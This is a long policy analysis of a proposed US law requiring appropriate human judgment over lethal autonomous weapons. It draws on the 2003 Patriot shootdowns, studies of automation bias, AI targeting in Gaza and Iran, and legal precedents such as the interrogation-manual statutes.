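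Supervision can also be less demanding than approving every shot. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* recommends that operators watch for signs that a whole system is going wrong, such as attacks drifting from the expected pattern. One person might supervise a large swarm this way, but only while the communications link to it works.

The waiver would help if the defense secretary issued one before a battle. But the error test would be hardest to apply to drones that search beyond radio range, which need a waiver most.

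Rivals' autonomous weapons are a weaker argument against the clause. A gun that fires at anything that moves would shoot fleeing civilians as well as soldiers, so the United States could lawfully use it in few places even without Slotkin's bill. Bondar and Mande argue more usefully that Russia learns from every autonomous attack and that the US military should start experimenting in exercises. The clause would allow such experiments, because exercises involve no lethal force and experimental prototypes do not need senior review.

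## Whether human approval and supervision prevent mistaken attacks

Slotkin's clause relies on the people who judge and supervise an autonomous weapon to notice when it is about to attack the wrong target. The US Army has decades of experience with the Patriot, which can choose targets and fire by itself while its crew watches. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries with soldiers at the controls shot down two allied aircraft.

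### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired and killed the two airmen in a British Tornado, which had been descending to its base in Kuwait.

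According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that the descending jet met them. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed, but Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and "trust the Patriot system". The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew also lacked a full picture of the airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

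DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. People had authorized the shot, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the machine.

Commanders responded by adding a human check. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Then radar interference made a ballistic missile appear where there was none. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The officer had forgotten, or never knew, that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor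 hit it, killing the pilot.

Patriot operators can stop an interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not done so. Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied both shootdowns, thinks the board was judging with hindsight. He doubts that the crew knew it had engaged an F/A-18, and being able to abort helps little when operators don't know that anything is wrong.

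### What the inquiries concluded about supervision

Hawley (2007) calculated in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that 18% of US Patriot units' engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq were mistakes, since they fired at nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, judged all nine missile interceptions successful or probably successful. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a tiny chance of misidentifying each one could lead to a shootdown.

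The board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not these conditions, and called for more operator involvement and control. In an inquiry quoted by Hawley, the Army called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". In a briefing, the Army blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which officers' skill at keeping track of everything else in the air had "atrophied" (Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003)).

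Hawley is less confident that more supervision would work, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. The general who asked for his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's experience, officials consider a requirement for human control met if "a warm body" is at the console. Slotkin's bill does not define "supervision", so officials could interpret that word just as loosely.

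Requiring approval for every shot can also leave a unit unable to defend itself. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody died because of the order. Hawley still favors a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack, when an operator who intervened too much could let missiles through.

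### Experiments on following a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people rely too much on machines (*automation bias*) or reject their good advice (*algorithm aversion*). About 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

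Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a moderate amount and 16% for those who knew most. This suggests that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI. But the advice was often correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants had got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to take advice.

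*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had taken the same test in the earlier study. When the AI was wrong on the easier pictures, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the civilians. The cadets were more willing to change their minds if the researchers told them that the adviser, human or AI, had been tested extensively.

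The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. The cadets' figure covers 516 trials, close to the 524 easier rounds in which they would be expected to get any AI advice, so it seems to include cadets who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it. The lower rate of following bad advice is more convincing, though the cadets looked at still pictures in a 12-minute survey rather than defending a base at night.

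People did much worse in an experiment by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The 135 participants briefly saw eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall the mark and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot disagreed with them at random in half the trials. When it did, they reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. The researchers did not intend the task to resemble real targeting. Participants had no way to check their memory, which probably made the robot more persuasive.

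In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), three researchers tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system. Participants were less willing to approve a strike based on intelligence from AI than from human officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky, one of the three researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limits. One limit is that approving fewer AI targets doesn't show that officers can spot the AI's mistakes, because they might be rejecting correct targets.

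AI advice sometimes makes no measurable difference to a person's decision to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian trainee officers protect colleagues with a simulated remote-controlled gun. The trainees watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared with an object such as a rifle or a camera. Some clips carried AI-style labels that could be right or wrong. The labels had no detectable effect on the decision to shoot, apparently because the trainees trusted what they saw, but the study could have missed a modest effect because the sample was small.

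But being able to see the evidence does not always prevent mistakes. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from a simulated AI. The AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

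These experiments differ too much for a firm conclusion, but people seem to resist bad advice best when they can check a plain fact, such as whether a man is holding a rifle. They do worse when the evidence is ambiguous, which is when a human check is most needed. Overruling a machine that is right can be just as deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

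### Quick approvals in Gaza and Iran

The Israeli military has used two AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza. Accounts conflict on how carefully people checked the recommendations. According to *Black Box Warfare*, Lavender produced more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign, and many operators reportedly approved targets in as little as 20 seconds (quoted in a reader comment on Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*).

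Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the early reports of 20-second decisions were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required in a target. Giving operators more time might have prevented some mistaken strikes if the early reports are right, but it might have changed little if, as Kahn and colleagues think, commanders had already decided how much uncertainty to accept.

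The Israeli military's stated principle is that only a commander can make the final decision to use force, according to the legal journal JUSTICE. This is consistent with both accounts, since it specifies who approves a strike but not how closely the commander reviews it.

In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven targeting system to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Admiral Brad Cooper has given an assurance that humans make the final decisions, but this does not show how much they check each target. If 20 people, the number the XVIII Airborne Corps has used for targeting, each spent 12 hours checking the 5,000 targets that Maven can reportedly process in a day, they would have less than three minutes per target. The actual time could be much longer, because the military does not attack everything Maven processes.

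At least one strike in Iran appears to have gone wrong despite human review. A Global Security Review commentary argues that outdated intelligence, not AI, probably caused a strike on a school next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. People had validated the target using satellite images and intelligence reviews. If this account is correct, another approval would have helped only if the person giving it had better information.

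Such information may be hard to find if one system supplies most of it. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists estimating collateral damage among the tasks that Maven's tools support. An officer who checks a proposed target in Maven may therefore also rely on Maven to learn that civilians live next door.

Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of lawful targets than about mistaken ones. He imagines an AI system that proposes 50 lawful targets a day, where human analysts might have found 100 in a year. Armies have never had to attack every target the law allows, and often they lacked the means to find them all. His argument is theoretical, but it points to a limit of human approval, because a reviewer who looks only for errors would approve all of those targets.

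### What makes a human check useful

More time helps operators if it brings new information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have benefited from waiting, because the aircraft's path was about to change. But an operator who has only the machine's label might learn nothing more by studying it for a minute.

The same problem limits the common remedy of having people commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, along with a manageable workload and written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing. But the participants in Holbrook's experiment also answered first, and most still switched to the robot's answer when it differed from theirs. The book's proposal to audit a sample of the cases where people agreed with the machine looks more useful for the military, because it could expose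 operators who approve everything.

Training has to include cases in which the machine is wrong. After 2003 the Army began teaching Patriot crews to question the system's identifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script, and that soldiers changed jobs before they became truly proficient. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) recommends formally examining people who use AI decision aids in lethal operations and regularly certifying their units. Rest also matters, since tired participants in an experiment on detecting undersea threats became more confident in their false alarms (*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*).

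Slotkin's ban mentions none of these conditions. The waiver notice must describe training and the procedures for turning off a weapon's functions, so the bill requires the most detail about human control when the secretary waives the requirement for it. Apart from the waiver notice, any specific duties come from Directive 3000.09, through the compliance rule.

| Condition | Slotkin's ban | Directive 3000.09, through the compliance rule |
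|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | No minimum | No minimum |
| Information from a separate source | Not required | Not required |
| Training | Not mentioned | Required, with periodic reviews |
| Power to abort | Required only on the strict reading | Procedures for turning functions on and off, but no clear duty to make every attack stoppable |

The bill doesn't require a minimum decision time or a separate source of information, which might have saved the Tornado. A fixed minimum time would be unworkable for missile defense, but the bill could require a separate source wherever the mission allows one. The ban and the compliance rule don't normally cover software like Maven, although a House proposal would require people to verify AI-generated targets.

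The Pentagon can fail to apply even its existing principles when it buys software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows a hypothetical AI targeting program through the department's software acquisition rules. The department has plenty of guidance on human oversight, but these rules do not require a planning document on it or set a standard test for it at reviews. A program could therefore pass its planning reviews without a document explaining how operators would override the software.

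## What would change if the policy became law

Slotkin's ban uses the directive's central phrase, and her compliance rule would make much of the rest of the directive legally binding. An Army unit with an approved drone and well-trained operators might notice no difference on the day the bill took effect, because the bill would change who has power over the rules more than it would change how such a unit operates.

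| Power | Now | If the bill became law |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the rule | The Pentagon's leaders, or the president by order | Only Congress could weaken it, but the Pentagon could still add stricter policies |
| Waiving it | The deputy secretary for senior review, and presumably the Barrier Removal Board for the rest | The secretary in person, though the deputy's waiver would probably survive |
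| Being told | The defense committees learn of changes, waivers and deployments | They would also learn of the secretary's waivers within five days |
| Enforcing it | Commanders, inspectors general and Congress | The same people, with a statute to cite |

### A presidential order to rewrite the directive

The Pentagon can currently change its policy with one official's signature. According to the Department of Defense text, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version, which cancelled the 2012 one.

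Other AI policies have changed just as easily. Since 2021, the department has used "Responsible AI" for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. According to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, Hegseth's January 2026 strategy added that Responsible AI means using models free from suppliers' limits on lawful military uses. Liang reads Hegseth's "any lawful use" order as a sign that the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints.

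A president can also order a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, directs that the secretary "shall issue an update" to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year. The same memorandum rescinded President Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, and Congress did not vote on either step.

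The memorandum calls for an update that will "account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" and respect "the chain of command and operational authorities". It does not mention human judgment. The nearest phrase, "appropriate human oversight", appears in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for such oversight.

The update must also fit the administration's wider AI policy, which could make it looser or stricter. Agencies have to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official might count senior review as one. But agencies must also make sure that AI is "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". If the Pentagon applied that definition to every weapon in flight, it would rule out a missile that nobody can call back, which the 2023 directive may allow. The Pentagon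 could also apply the definition more loosely and count fixing the missile's software before the next launch as corrective action.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. No public report of one seems to have appeared by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so there is no new wording on human judgment to compare with the old. Vincent's 2 December article on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous warfare does not mention an update, but this is weak evidence that none was issued, because the article is about the new command. The defense committees may know more, since Hegseth, if he met the deadline, had to tell them by 3 October what had changed and why.

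Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what the department was considering. He had received no answer when NOTUS published *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. He worried that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war.

### Fixing the rule at January 2023

Slotkin's compliance rule cites the version of the directive dated 25 January 2023. Courts generally read a reference to a dated document as excluding later changes, so updating the directive would not change the legal duty.

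If a new directive let regional commanders approve the tank-hunting drone without senior review, the Army could follow it under current law as soon as it took effect. Under Slotkin's bill, the Army would still need the two reviews that the 2023 directive requires, unless the secretary or the deputy secretary waived them.

The date would also keep later improvements to the directive out of the law. Tan wants clearer definitions, and the CSIS paper recommends that the directive cover targeting software. The Pentagon could adopt both changes as policy and order the services to comply, but a later secretary could cancel them because only the 2023 requirements would have the force of law.

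In 2023, the Pentagon stopped requiring senior review for networked defenses located away from the base they protect. If Congress had already passed a similar law citing the 2012 directive, that review would still be legally required. But the law would also have omitted the limit on the area of an attack and the definition of a specific target group, both of which the Pentagon added in 2023.

Fixing the directive's 2023 text in law could also cause problems when the Defense Department reorganizes. The directive gives the Chief Digital and AI Officer a seat on the working group that advises senior reviewers, according to the Congressional Research Service. That officer's office replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department abolished in 2022, and GAO reports that the department moved the newer office under the under secretary for research and engineering in August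 2025. If the department abolished this office too, its lawyers would have to decide whether a review without it was legal. They would probably decide that it was, because the bill requires weapons to be "consistent with" the directive, which is a looser standard than exact compliance.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of the law, but it applies less to the directive's main requirements, such as testing weapons under realistic conditions and training their operators, which will make sense whatever the software can do. Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 rewrite, told NOTUS that it was meant to adapt to new technology.

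Congress could update the date, but the change would not be automatic. The House's draft defense bill would order the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If Congress passed both that order and Slotkin's clause, the Pentagon would have to write a new directive while its weapons would still have to be consistent with the old one. These duties would not conflict if the new directive only added requirements, but the added requirements would remain policy rather than law.

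The date matters less for the ban, which does not cite the directive. The Pentagon could issue an update that defined "appropriate levels of human judgment" as whatever the commander thought sufficient, and use that definition to interpret the ban. The compliance rule would make this harder, because the 2023 text would still require safeguards such as testing, training and an interface that operators understand.

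### Fewer people who could set the rule aside

If the bill became law, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive the 2023 requirements, including the testing duties, because it can waive only rules that are not set by statute.

The bill would give the secretary a waiver, and the deputy secretary could probably still waive senior review, because the bill would write the 2023 policy into law, including that permission. If the Pentagon later removed the deputy's waiver from its policy, skipping that review might violate the new policy but not the statute.

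### What Congress must already be told

The bill's reporting duties would be less of a change than they might seem, because Congress has added one in each of the last three annual defense acts. The Congressional Research Service lists them:

| Defense act | What the secretary must report to the defense committees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with a description and the reasons | Within 30 days |
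| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | The approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Any waiver under the directive | Within 30 days |

Slotkin's bill would add a five-day notice requirement for waivers of the lethal-force clause, including test results that compare the weapon's errors with those of human operators. The short deadline is useful because a short war could be over in 30 days. The test results are probably more useful, since none of the existing duties seems to require such a comparison.

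The law would still leave a large gap in congressional oversight. If the Pentagon's lawyers decided that a launch order satisfied the ban, the department would not have to give Congress the five-day notice. Congress should learn of the weapon's deployment from the annual report, but perhaps many months later, and the report need not explain how the lawyers interpreted "appropriate". A short amendment could require the secretary to send the committees any legal opinion that interprets the ban.

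### Enforcement inside the military

Service members can already be punished for ignoring rules on weapons, because Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it a crime to fail to obey a lawful order or regulation, or to be derelict in one's duties. The military's trial manual recognizes duties that come from statutes, regulations, orders or custom. Slotkin's bill would add a statutory duty, though a commander who sent out a drone without understanding it might already be derelict.

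A conviction would still be difficult. Prosecutors would have to prove that the officer knew or should have known about the duty, and the phrase "appropriate levels" leaves a lot of room for honest mistakes. Skipping a required training course would be easier to punish. Commanders also heavily influence whom the military charges, and they may be reluctant to charge an officer for using a weapon as they ordered.

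The bill would constrain the Pentagon's leaders more than the current directive does. A defense secretary can now tell the Army to ignore part of the directive, because the department's leaders control that policy. If a statute required the Army to follow that part, the same instruction would be unlawful, and a military lawyer could object to it on legal grounds. Today the lawyer could do little more than call it unwise.

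An officer who refused the order and turned out to be wrong about the bill's meaning could face a court-martial, because military law presumes that orders are lawful. An objection is therefore more likely to succeed if lawyers raise it during planning than if a drone operator raises it during a battle.

Inspectors general can investigate violations of either a policy or a law, but they can only recommend changes. In *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s...* (2025), the Pentagon's Office of Inspector General examined how the department governs its AI. It listed one recommendation as "closed", meaning it had verified that the department had fixed the problem. The other was only "resolved", meaning managers had agreed to act or had proposed a way to do so.

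By law, the secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive matters, such as operational plans, if the secretary considers it necessary for national security. The inspector general must then inform Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with the Pentagon's in January 2025. Slotkin's bill would leave both powers in place, so the secretary who signed a waiver might be able to block an investigation of it.

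### Money and hearings

Congress could enforce a limit more directly by refusing to fund weapons that violate it. A funding ban can take effect before a battle, because the officials who sign contracts and release money must check that Congress allows the spending. Slotkin's bill contains no such ban, but Congress could add one to the Pentagon's annual funding bill, for example by forbidding the department to spend money on fielding any autonomous weapon that has not passed senior review.

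Funding bans have limits too. In 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five Taliban prisoners held at Guantánamo Bay for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that a funding law required. Congressional auditors concluded that the Pentagon had broken that law and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not made available. The administration replied that waiting would have endangered Bergdahl's life. Nobody was prosecuted, and the prisoners were already in Qatar when the auditors reported.

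Lawmakers can also hold hearings, demand documents, delay nominations and withhold money for something the secretary values. The defense act for fiscal 2026 withheld a quarter of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave the defense committees unedited video of its attacks on suspected drug boats. A statute on autonomous weapons would help in these disputes because members could ask whether the secretary had broken the law instead of debating whether a policy was wise. But they would still need enough votes to impose a penalty.

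### Why courts would seldom hear a case

People whose relatives died in an unlawful drone attack would have the clearest reason to sue, but the AI Guardrails Act does not give them a right to do so. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies, would not help them much because it excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war". The government could also argue that a trial would expose military secrets.

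Courts also avoid political questions, which they think the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. In *bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit over a drone strike in Yemen on this ground. The plaintiffs argued that the strike had killed two innocent men, one of them a cleric who preached against al-Qaeda. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required the dismissal but worried that nobody else would check the executive, and called congressional oversight "a joke".

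A statute might reduce that obstacle. In an earlier case about a US missile attack on a factory in Sudan, Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote that the Supreme Court had never applied the political question doctrine to an alleged violation of a statute. Judges routinely interpret statutes, so on this view a court could decide whether Slotkin's ban requires a person to be able to stop a missile, even though deciding whether an attack was wise is outside judges' ordinary work. But most of Kavanaugh's colleagues did not adopt his reasoning, and plaintiffs would still need a right to sue.

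A contract dispute might bring the clause before a court more easily. A company that had agreed to provide its model to the Pentagon for "any lawful use" might refuse to support a drone it thought violated the ban. To decide whether the company had broken its contract, a court might then have to decide what the ban means. The court-martial of an officer who had refused to launch the drone could raise the same question.

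### The president's power to command

A president might argue that the clause interferes with the commander in chief's constitutional power, because commanders have to decide which weapons to use and how closely to watch them. Suppose enemy jamming cuts the link to drones that are defending American troops by hunting nearby tanks. On the strict reading, the law would require the drones to stop, even if the commander thought soldiers would die as a result.

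This argument has some support in the case law. In an 1866 opinion in *Ex parte Milligan*, Chief Justice Salmon Chase accepted that Congress has broad powers over war but denied that it could pass a law that "interferes with the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". Congress could not, for example, order a general to attack a particular hill.

But the Constitution also lets Congress raise armies, decide what to spend on them and make rules for the "Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". In 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he defies Congress. Jackson thought Congress's power to make rules for the military could "to some unknown extent impinge upon even command functions". In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), a case about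 military trials at Guantánamo Bay, the court said a president may not disregard limits Congress has properly imposed under its own war powers.

Congress has limited how the military fights since the country's early years. During an undeclared naval war with France, it authorized the Navy to seize American ships sailing *to* French ports. President John Adams's administration told captains to seize ships coming *from* them as well. Captain George Little did so, and in 1804 the Supreme Court held him personally liable for the damage, even though he had followed the president's instructions. Courts now give officials much more protection from such claims, but the case shows that a president's order does not always override a statute.

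Slotkin's clause looks more like a rule for the armed forces than an order about how to fight a campaign, because it applies to every operation and leaves commanders to choose their targets and tactics. The flexible standard and the waiver also reduce the conflict with the president's power as commander in chief. The president's case would be strongest in a sudden attack, when the secretary had no time to compile error rates and sign a certification. An exception for such emergencies, with a report to Congress afterward, would protect the rest of the clause from that argument.

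### How Congress made an interrogation manual binding

Congress has turned a Pentagon document into law before. For decades, the Army's manual on questioning prisoners was only policy, so Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld could allow harsher methods without a vote in Congress. On 2 December 2002, he approved such methods for Guantánamo Bay, including stress positions, hoods and the use of dogs to frighten prisoners. He withdrew the approval six weeks later, also without a vote, after the Navy's top civilian lawyer objected.

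After photographs of abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq became public, Senator John McCain, a Republican who had survived torture in Vietnam, proposed making the Army Field Manual's interrogation rules binding. The Senate backed him 90 to 9. The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 barred the Defense Department from using any interrogation method "not authorized by and listed in" the manual.

The 2005 act did not cite a specific edition of the Army's interrogation manual. McCain had told the Senate that he did not want to fix the manual's contents permanently, and the Army replaced it in September 2006. The new manual expressly banned waterboarding, hoods and dogs. It also added an appendix that let interrogators separate some prisoners from others for long periods, which human rights groups feared would permit harmful isolation. Congress did not vote on either change, though both altered what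 the law allowed.

The manual did not bind the CIA, and Slotkin's clause would not either. Congress passed a bill in 2008 to extend the manual to the agency, but President George W. Bush vetoed it. President Barack Obama applied the manual to the agency by executive order in 2009, and Congress made that requirement law in 2015. The 2015 law covers the manual then in force "or any similar successor". It requires regular reviews to ensure that the manual's interrogation practices do not involve force or threats of force, and the Pentagon must publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect.

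These laws suggest three ways to write a policy into a statute:

| How the law cites the policy | If the Pentagon weakens the policy | If the Pentagon improves it |
|---|---|---|
| A dated version, as in Slotkin's bill | The legal duty stays the same | The improvement is only policy |
| The current version, as in the 2005 act | The legal duty becomes weaker | The improvement becomes law |
| The current version with minimum standards, as in the 2015 law | The legal duty cannot fall below the minimum | The improvement becomes law |

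The 2015 law's approach would suit autonomous weapons best. Congress could require the Pentagon to follow the current directive and prohibit it from removing certain parts, such as senior review, realistic testing and operator training. Publishing revisions in advance would also address Gallego's complaint about the secrecy of the 2026 update. But agreeing on which parts to protect would be harder for Congress than citing an existing document.

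Bush raised the same constitutional objection that a president might raise against Slotkin's bill. When he signed the 2005 act, he said in a statement that he would interpret its rules on prisoners in line with his powers as commander in chief, which seemed to reserve a right to ignore them in some cases. No court appears to have ruled on whether the manual requirement is constitutional, and presidents of both parties have left it in place.

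The best test of the law came in 2017. Trump had promised during his campaign to bring back waterboarding, and said after taking office that he thought torture worked. He added that he would defer to his defense secretary, James Mattis, who opposed it, and would stay within the law. The government is not known to have resumed waterboarding. Mattis's opposition alone might have been enough, but with the law in place, the outcome did not depend on who was defense secretary.

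The precedent of the interrogation manual fits Slotkin's compliance rule better than her ban. An interrogator can check whether the manual lists a method, and an auditor can check whether a drone passed senior review, but neither can look up how much human judgment is "appropriate".

### Whether the Pentagon already complies

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the military fully complies with the law and its own policies, and that it keeps a person "in the loop" for critical operational decisions. If so, a new law might seem unnecessary.

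Taken literally, the assurance that a person chooses every target goes further than the directive. If it is true, the department's weapons are semi-autonomous and the clause does not apply to them. The Pentagon can argue that the bill is redundant or that it would take away weapons the military needs, but it can't easily make both arguments about the same weapon.

Even if the law changed nothing on the battlefield, it could still do harm. Officers have mistaken the directive for a ban on autonomous weapons, and a statute with the same vague standard might make them more cautious. Program managers might avoid useful designs for fear of a dispute with lawyers. The Pentagon could limit this by publishing examples of what it considers appropriate for different weapons, which it ought to do with or without a law.

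The benefit is like that of a written contract between people who already trust each other, which protects them if one side changes its mind. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the 2026 update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could "make a difference" with a law that put people at the center of decisions to use force. A future secretary might not share his view, and reliability does not guarantee human involvement, since commanders might supervise a very reliable weapon less.

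Some evidence also suggests that the Pentagon does not always follow its AI policies. GAO surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

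Those principles come from a 2021 memo, not from Directive 3000.09, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the problem is. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR, when describing the principles, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". A statute would have more authority than the directive, which has more than a memo.

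Making the policy law would not by itself provide the staff to carry it out. The office that helps projects apply the principles was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three positions by February 2026, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. If Congress made the directive binding without paying for enough testers, lawyers and trainers, more programs might apply for waivers or complete the reviews only as a formality.

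The law would matter most if the Pentagon decided to change its practice. Suppose a secretary wanted to send the tank-hunting drone into battle without testing it against jamming. Today, the secretary could change or waive the testing rule and send the committees an explanation, within 30 days if the directive itself changed. Under Slotkin's bill, the secretary would have to certify the drone's error rate, persuade Congress to change the law, or break it. A secretary who broke the law might never face a judge, but the department's lawyers, the officers who received the order and the company that supplied the software would all have a legal reason to refuse.

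## Rival bills and the defense authorization act

Slotkin said in June 2026 that she expected the Senate's NDAA for fiscal 2027 to include her text. The Senate Armed Services Committee, on which she sits, wrote limits on autonomous weapons into its draft that month. But Liang found that these limits mostly follow a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island. The draft and Slotkin's clause both use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment," though Coons and Reed could have taken it from the Pentagon's directive.

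### The other proposals

Senate Democrats introduced four more bills between 2 and 8 June, while the committee was preparing its draft. Gillibrand's (S. 4656) came first, followed by bills from Mark Kelly of Arizona (S. 4682), Adam Schiff of California (S. 4697), and Coons and Reed (S. 4707). In the House, Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California wrote a bill with Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican who holds Slotkin's old House seat.

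Gillibrand's bill would keep the department from using fully autonomous weapons until Congress passed a joint resolution allowing it. That takes a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature, and opponents in the Senate can usually insist on 60 votes. Under Slotkin's bill, the defense secretary could waive the limit alone and tell Congress up to five days later. A tank-hunting drone that nobody could call off would be much harder to send into battle under Gillibrand's bill. But a resolution allowing a kind of weapon would not authorize any particular attack, or settle whether a person had to approve the strike on a given tank.

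The House bill deals more with individual attacks. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" when the military uses AI in an intentionally lethal way, so an operator could comply by only watching the drone. But for five years, people would also have to check AI-generated targets by some means other than AI. If that covers targets picked by a weapon's own software, someone would have to confirm that a target was a tank before the drone could strike it, which nobody could do once the drone was out of radio range.

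This makes the House bill the closest of the proposals to requiring human authorization, although confirming that a vehicle is a tank is not quite the same as deciding to destroy it. Gillibrand's proposal is the closest to a ban. The five-year limit also suggests a different reason for involving people than the one Slotkin's office gives, which is that somebody should answer for each death. Letting the check expire makes more sense if it is there because today's AI makes too many mistakes, as Amodei argued.

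The House bill also settles two matters that Slotkin's leaves open. It exempts missile defense, so a ship's captain could switch the Phalanx to automatic without asking a lawyer whether doing so involves enough judgment. It also covers "intentionally" lethal uses, which seems to leave out attacks on machines that the commander believes, perhaps wrongly, are empty.

| | Slotkin | Gillibrand | Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs |
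|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Lethal force by autonomous weapons that use AI | Fully autonomous weapons, and "high consequence" uses of AI such as support for lethal targeting | Intentionally lethal uses of AI |
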